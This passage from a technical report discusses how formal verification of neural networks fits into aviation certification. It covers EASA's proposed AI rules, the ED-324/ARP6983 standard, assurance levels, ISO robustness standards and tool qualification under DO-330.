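Whether a proof meets a requirement depends on how the requirement is worded. The heating controller's proof covers every temperature in its requirement, so it fully meets that requirement when combined with a limit on the rounding error. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks would cover only a small part of a requirement to turn whenever an intruder approaches from ahead. The Safety Net's comparison at every grid point fully meets a requirement to give the table's advice at those points.

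The difficult part of the stability objective is covering "the entire ODD". Proofs around test images or sampled sensor windows leave most of the domain uncovered, so they support the objective but don't meet it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the robustness objective as also including behaviour in adverse or abnormal situations. The remaining-life proofs that cover changes to a few sensor readings could support a requirement about faulty readings. A requirement about heavy rain could be verified only after someone had described the rain's effect on the image in a form that a verifier can check.

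### From the concept paper to binding rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first step towards turning this guidance into rules. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended at first for the aviation areas named in Article 108 of the Act and possibly for others later.

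In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be and would bar safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers could still retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. This arrangement suits verifiers, because each proof covers one fixed set of weights.

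NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework, which a second proposal is meant to connect to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* gave February as the end of the consultation on NPA 2025-07.

EASA (2026) next released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. In September, a conference paper by EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 and the proposed third issue among the agency's recent work but did not list a second NPA, which suggests that none had appeared by then. In the meantime, applicants have to agree the details with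 EASA case by case.

### The machine learning constituent

Industry is writing a standard to go with these rules. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, calls it ED-324, and SAE International, its partner in the United States, calls it ARP6983. A joint committee of companies, authorities and universities has worked on the subject since 2019.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) uses the machine learning constituent as its unit of assurance. Slides on Draft 7 define a constituent as one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, which engineers assess as a single entity. This closely resembles the component in this report, except that a constituent can contain several networks. For example, all 45 ACAS Xu networks and the code that selects one of them could form one constituent, in which case a proof about a single network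 would cover only part of what the authority has to approve.

Draft 7 covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. These include every network in the earlier cases that learned from a table, labelled images or sensor histories. The committee leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, to a later issue of the document.

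The standard also separates the trained model from its implementation. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to compare the two after integration, because examining individual pieces of software or hardware cannot show whether they behave alike. A team with a "holds" verdict for the trained model therefore needs evidence, such as a proved margin, that the property still holds after the change in arithmetic.

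The standard's publication has been delayed. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so engineers who want to know how a verification result fits into the process may have to wait for the examples even after the standard is published.

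### What the limit at level C means

Aviation rules assign development assurance levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for catastrophic failures, which can destroy the aircraft and kill many people. Level B is for hazardous failures, level C for major ones and level D for minor ones. Draft 7 does not go above level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B either.

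Before using the draft standard, developers have to assess how the aircraft function could fail. If the assessment assigns the network level A or B, the standard does not apply. Developers therefore cannot use it to gain approval for a network whose error alone could cause a catastrophe, however many properties they have proved.

Designers can try to lower a network's assurance level through the system's architecture, because aviation practice can allow a lower level for one item if an independent item protects against its errors. For example, a conventional level A monitor might override the network's command before it becomes dangerous. The designers would have to show that the monitor works independently and reacts in time. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that being part of a larger system doesn't by itself justify a lower level for a network.

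Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could lead to a catastrophic emergency. Their Safety Net uses the network's output only at grid points where an exhaustive check has shown it to be correct. This is a good reason to trust the component, but it doesn't automatically move the network to level C. An authority would have to decide whether the check and the correction table provide enough protection.

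The limit keeps networks out of the functions for which proofs would be most useful. For large airliners, the usual target is at most one major failure in 100,000 flight hours and one catastrophic failure in a billion. The formula for failure-free tests implies that 100 aircraft flying continuously would need about four months to demonstrate the first rate with 95% confidence, and more than 3,400 years to demonstrate the second. Authorities don't normally require such a measured rate for software, but the comparison shows that testing alone is an impractical way to demonstrate the target for catastrophic failures.

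The caution is still reasonable because, at level A, a missing property or a false "holds" result could lead to many deaths, and there is little service experience with networks to reveal such mistakes. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted machine learning into existing assurance processes up to level C, including a classifier for runway signs, and say that higher levels need dedicated methods.

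### ISO standards for robustness

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for neural networks in any industry. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess robustness with formal methods, including the solvers, bounding methods and reachable sets used in the earlier cases. The developer models the network, states a requirement mathematically and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, which correspond to the three verdicts.

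The standard distinguishes four kinds of property:

- Stability concerns whether the output stays the same when the input changes. Local robustness of a classifier belongs here.
- Sensitivity concerns how much the output varies. A reachable set for a remaining-life estimate gives a guaranteed limit.
- Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most.
- Reachability concerns whether a system that the network controls can enter a given set of states, such as a near collision.

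A stability criterion has to specify the input domain, the output values and the expected property. The standard's clause on stability sets no perturbation radius or pass threshold, so two companies could follow it and prove very different things. The clause requires a stability property to hold throughout a stated domain, not only on a test set. A developer could still define that domain as the neighbourhood of one photograph, although according to the standard, local guarantees do not extend to other samples.

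It also says that global properties are easier to specify when each input has a meaning, as in air traffic collision avoidance. An engineer can choose sensible limits for distance and speed, but not for a single pixel value, which has no such meaning by itself. This difference affects approval more than the choice of verifier does, because no tool can supply a missing description of the domain.

A third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. In it, ISO requires developers to choose and justify their thresholds before the assessment. They must test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, and compare the results for each part of the domain with that part's threshold. With a hypothetical threshold of 65%, TaxiNet's heading estimates would pass on the full image set, where 70% were correct, but fail on the dark images, where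 53.87% were.

The draft also states that when developers adapt a network to particular hardware, they should check statistically that it still meets its thresholds, and consider both the precision of each operation and the reordering of sums. Such a test can reveal a large loss of accuracy, but it could easily miss the single-precision violation in the running example, which affects the eighth decimal place.

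ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It treats robustness as one of several properties that matter to the safety of an AI system, and developers combine evidence about robustness with evidence about data, testing and operation in an assurance argument. A robustness result is useful in that argument if it helps show that the system meets a safety requirement. If an emergency braking system must detect pedestrians in rain, for example, tests or proofs with realistic rain would support that requirement far better than a proof about tiny pixel changes.

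### Letting a proof replace a test

Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the aviation standard DO-178C, has allowed developers to replace some reviews and tests of conventional software with formal analysis. The method must be sound, its notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the developers must justify every assumption. An incomplete verifier can meet these conditions, because an "unknown" result is not a false claim, though it earns no certification credit. A "holds" result from SobolBox could not meet them, because it comes from sampling.

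If proofs also replace the usual measures of test coverage, DO-333 requires evidence that the set of requirements is complete and that the code contains no unintended functions. Such evidence would be very hard to produce for a network. Proving all ten ACAS Xu properties could justify leaving out tests of those properties, but not other tests. A complete specification, such as the lookup table behind a Safety Net, comes much closer to what DO-333 requires.

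A verifier that replaces tests becomes a source of risk itself. Suppose tests would catch 90% of faulty networks and a verifier would wrongly approve 1% of them. If their errors are independent, using both lets through 0.1% of the faulty networks, and dropping the tests raises this to 1%. DO-330, the standard for tool qualification, is meant to control this kind of error when a tool replaces or automates a step and nobody checks its output.

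DO-330 has five levels of rigour, and the required level depends on what the tool could do wrong. A code generator may need the strictest level because it can put an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a verifier can only miss an error that is already there. A verifier for a level C component would normally need the lightest level, at which the user states what the tool must do and shows that it does so in the intended setting. For a level A or B component, it would need the next stricter level if its results also justified dropping other kinds of checks.

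The lightest level doesn't require inspecting how the developers wrote the tool, so an AI-written verifier such as Vibecheck would face the same tests as any other. VNN-COMP results and problems with known answers could contribute to those tests, but only if they involve the same version of the verifier and similar networks and properties.

EASA's September paper suggests that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By the same principle, developers could also use a large, unqualified verifier and qualify only a small proof checker. This seems the most promising route for verifiers, because teams could change the search code for speed without repeating tool qualification each time.

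### How much credit a proof deserves

Supporters of giving certification credit for formal verification can point out that aviation already does so for ordinary code. Christensen and colleagues add that no finite test set can establish correct behaviour across a very large input space. A developer who has proved that a model meets a requirement for every input gains little from testing that requirement on a few thousand inputs. If the authority still demands all the usual tests, verification only adds cost, and few companies will invest in it.

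Authorities currently tend to treat proof as one piece of supporting evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that formal methods are among the techniques still "being explored as acceptable means of compliance" in Europe. A survey that Christensen and colleagues cite found that formal verification, in-service monitoring and architectural restrictions each meet only some of the certification objectives. The draft standard ISO/IEC 42119-3 likewise presents formal methods as one approach to checking AI systems.

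In the first American example, Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the FAA agreed on a way to approve it at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the company's submission as an account of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and they mention no formal verification. This level of evidence seems proportionate for advice that a pilot can ignore.

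The FAA may nevertheless have more use for verifiers at higher levels. It has criticised the draft standard for focusing more on the development process than on the deployed product. It wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as precision, expected error and sensitivity (how much the output changes when an input changes). A reachable set can guarantee a limit on sensitivity within a region, which no development record can do. It does not show the expected error against the right answers, so the applicant would still need representative data.

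The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted by Halldale, also objects that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their decisions. A proof does not solve this problem, because it can guarantee that an estimate stays below 50 hours without explaining to a mechanic why the estimate is 42. EASA also asks for explanations in its objectives, though defenders of proof could argue that a firm limit protects people better than a plausible explanation.

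The case for credit is strongest when a requirement translates exactly into a property, the region covers all the conditions in which the requirement applies, and the team has controlled errors in the tool and the arithmetic. The proof should then replace tests of that requirement on the model. The team would still need to test the sensors, the installed hardware and the pilot's response, and to monitor for conditions outside the region. Small controllers and table-based systems can sometimes meet these criteria, but a camera network usually can't because nobody can yet define the region of images that its requirement covers.
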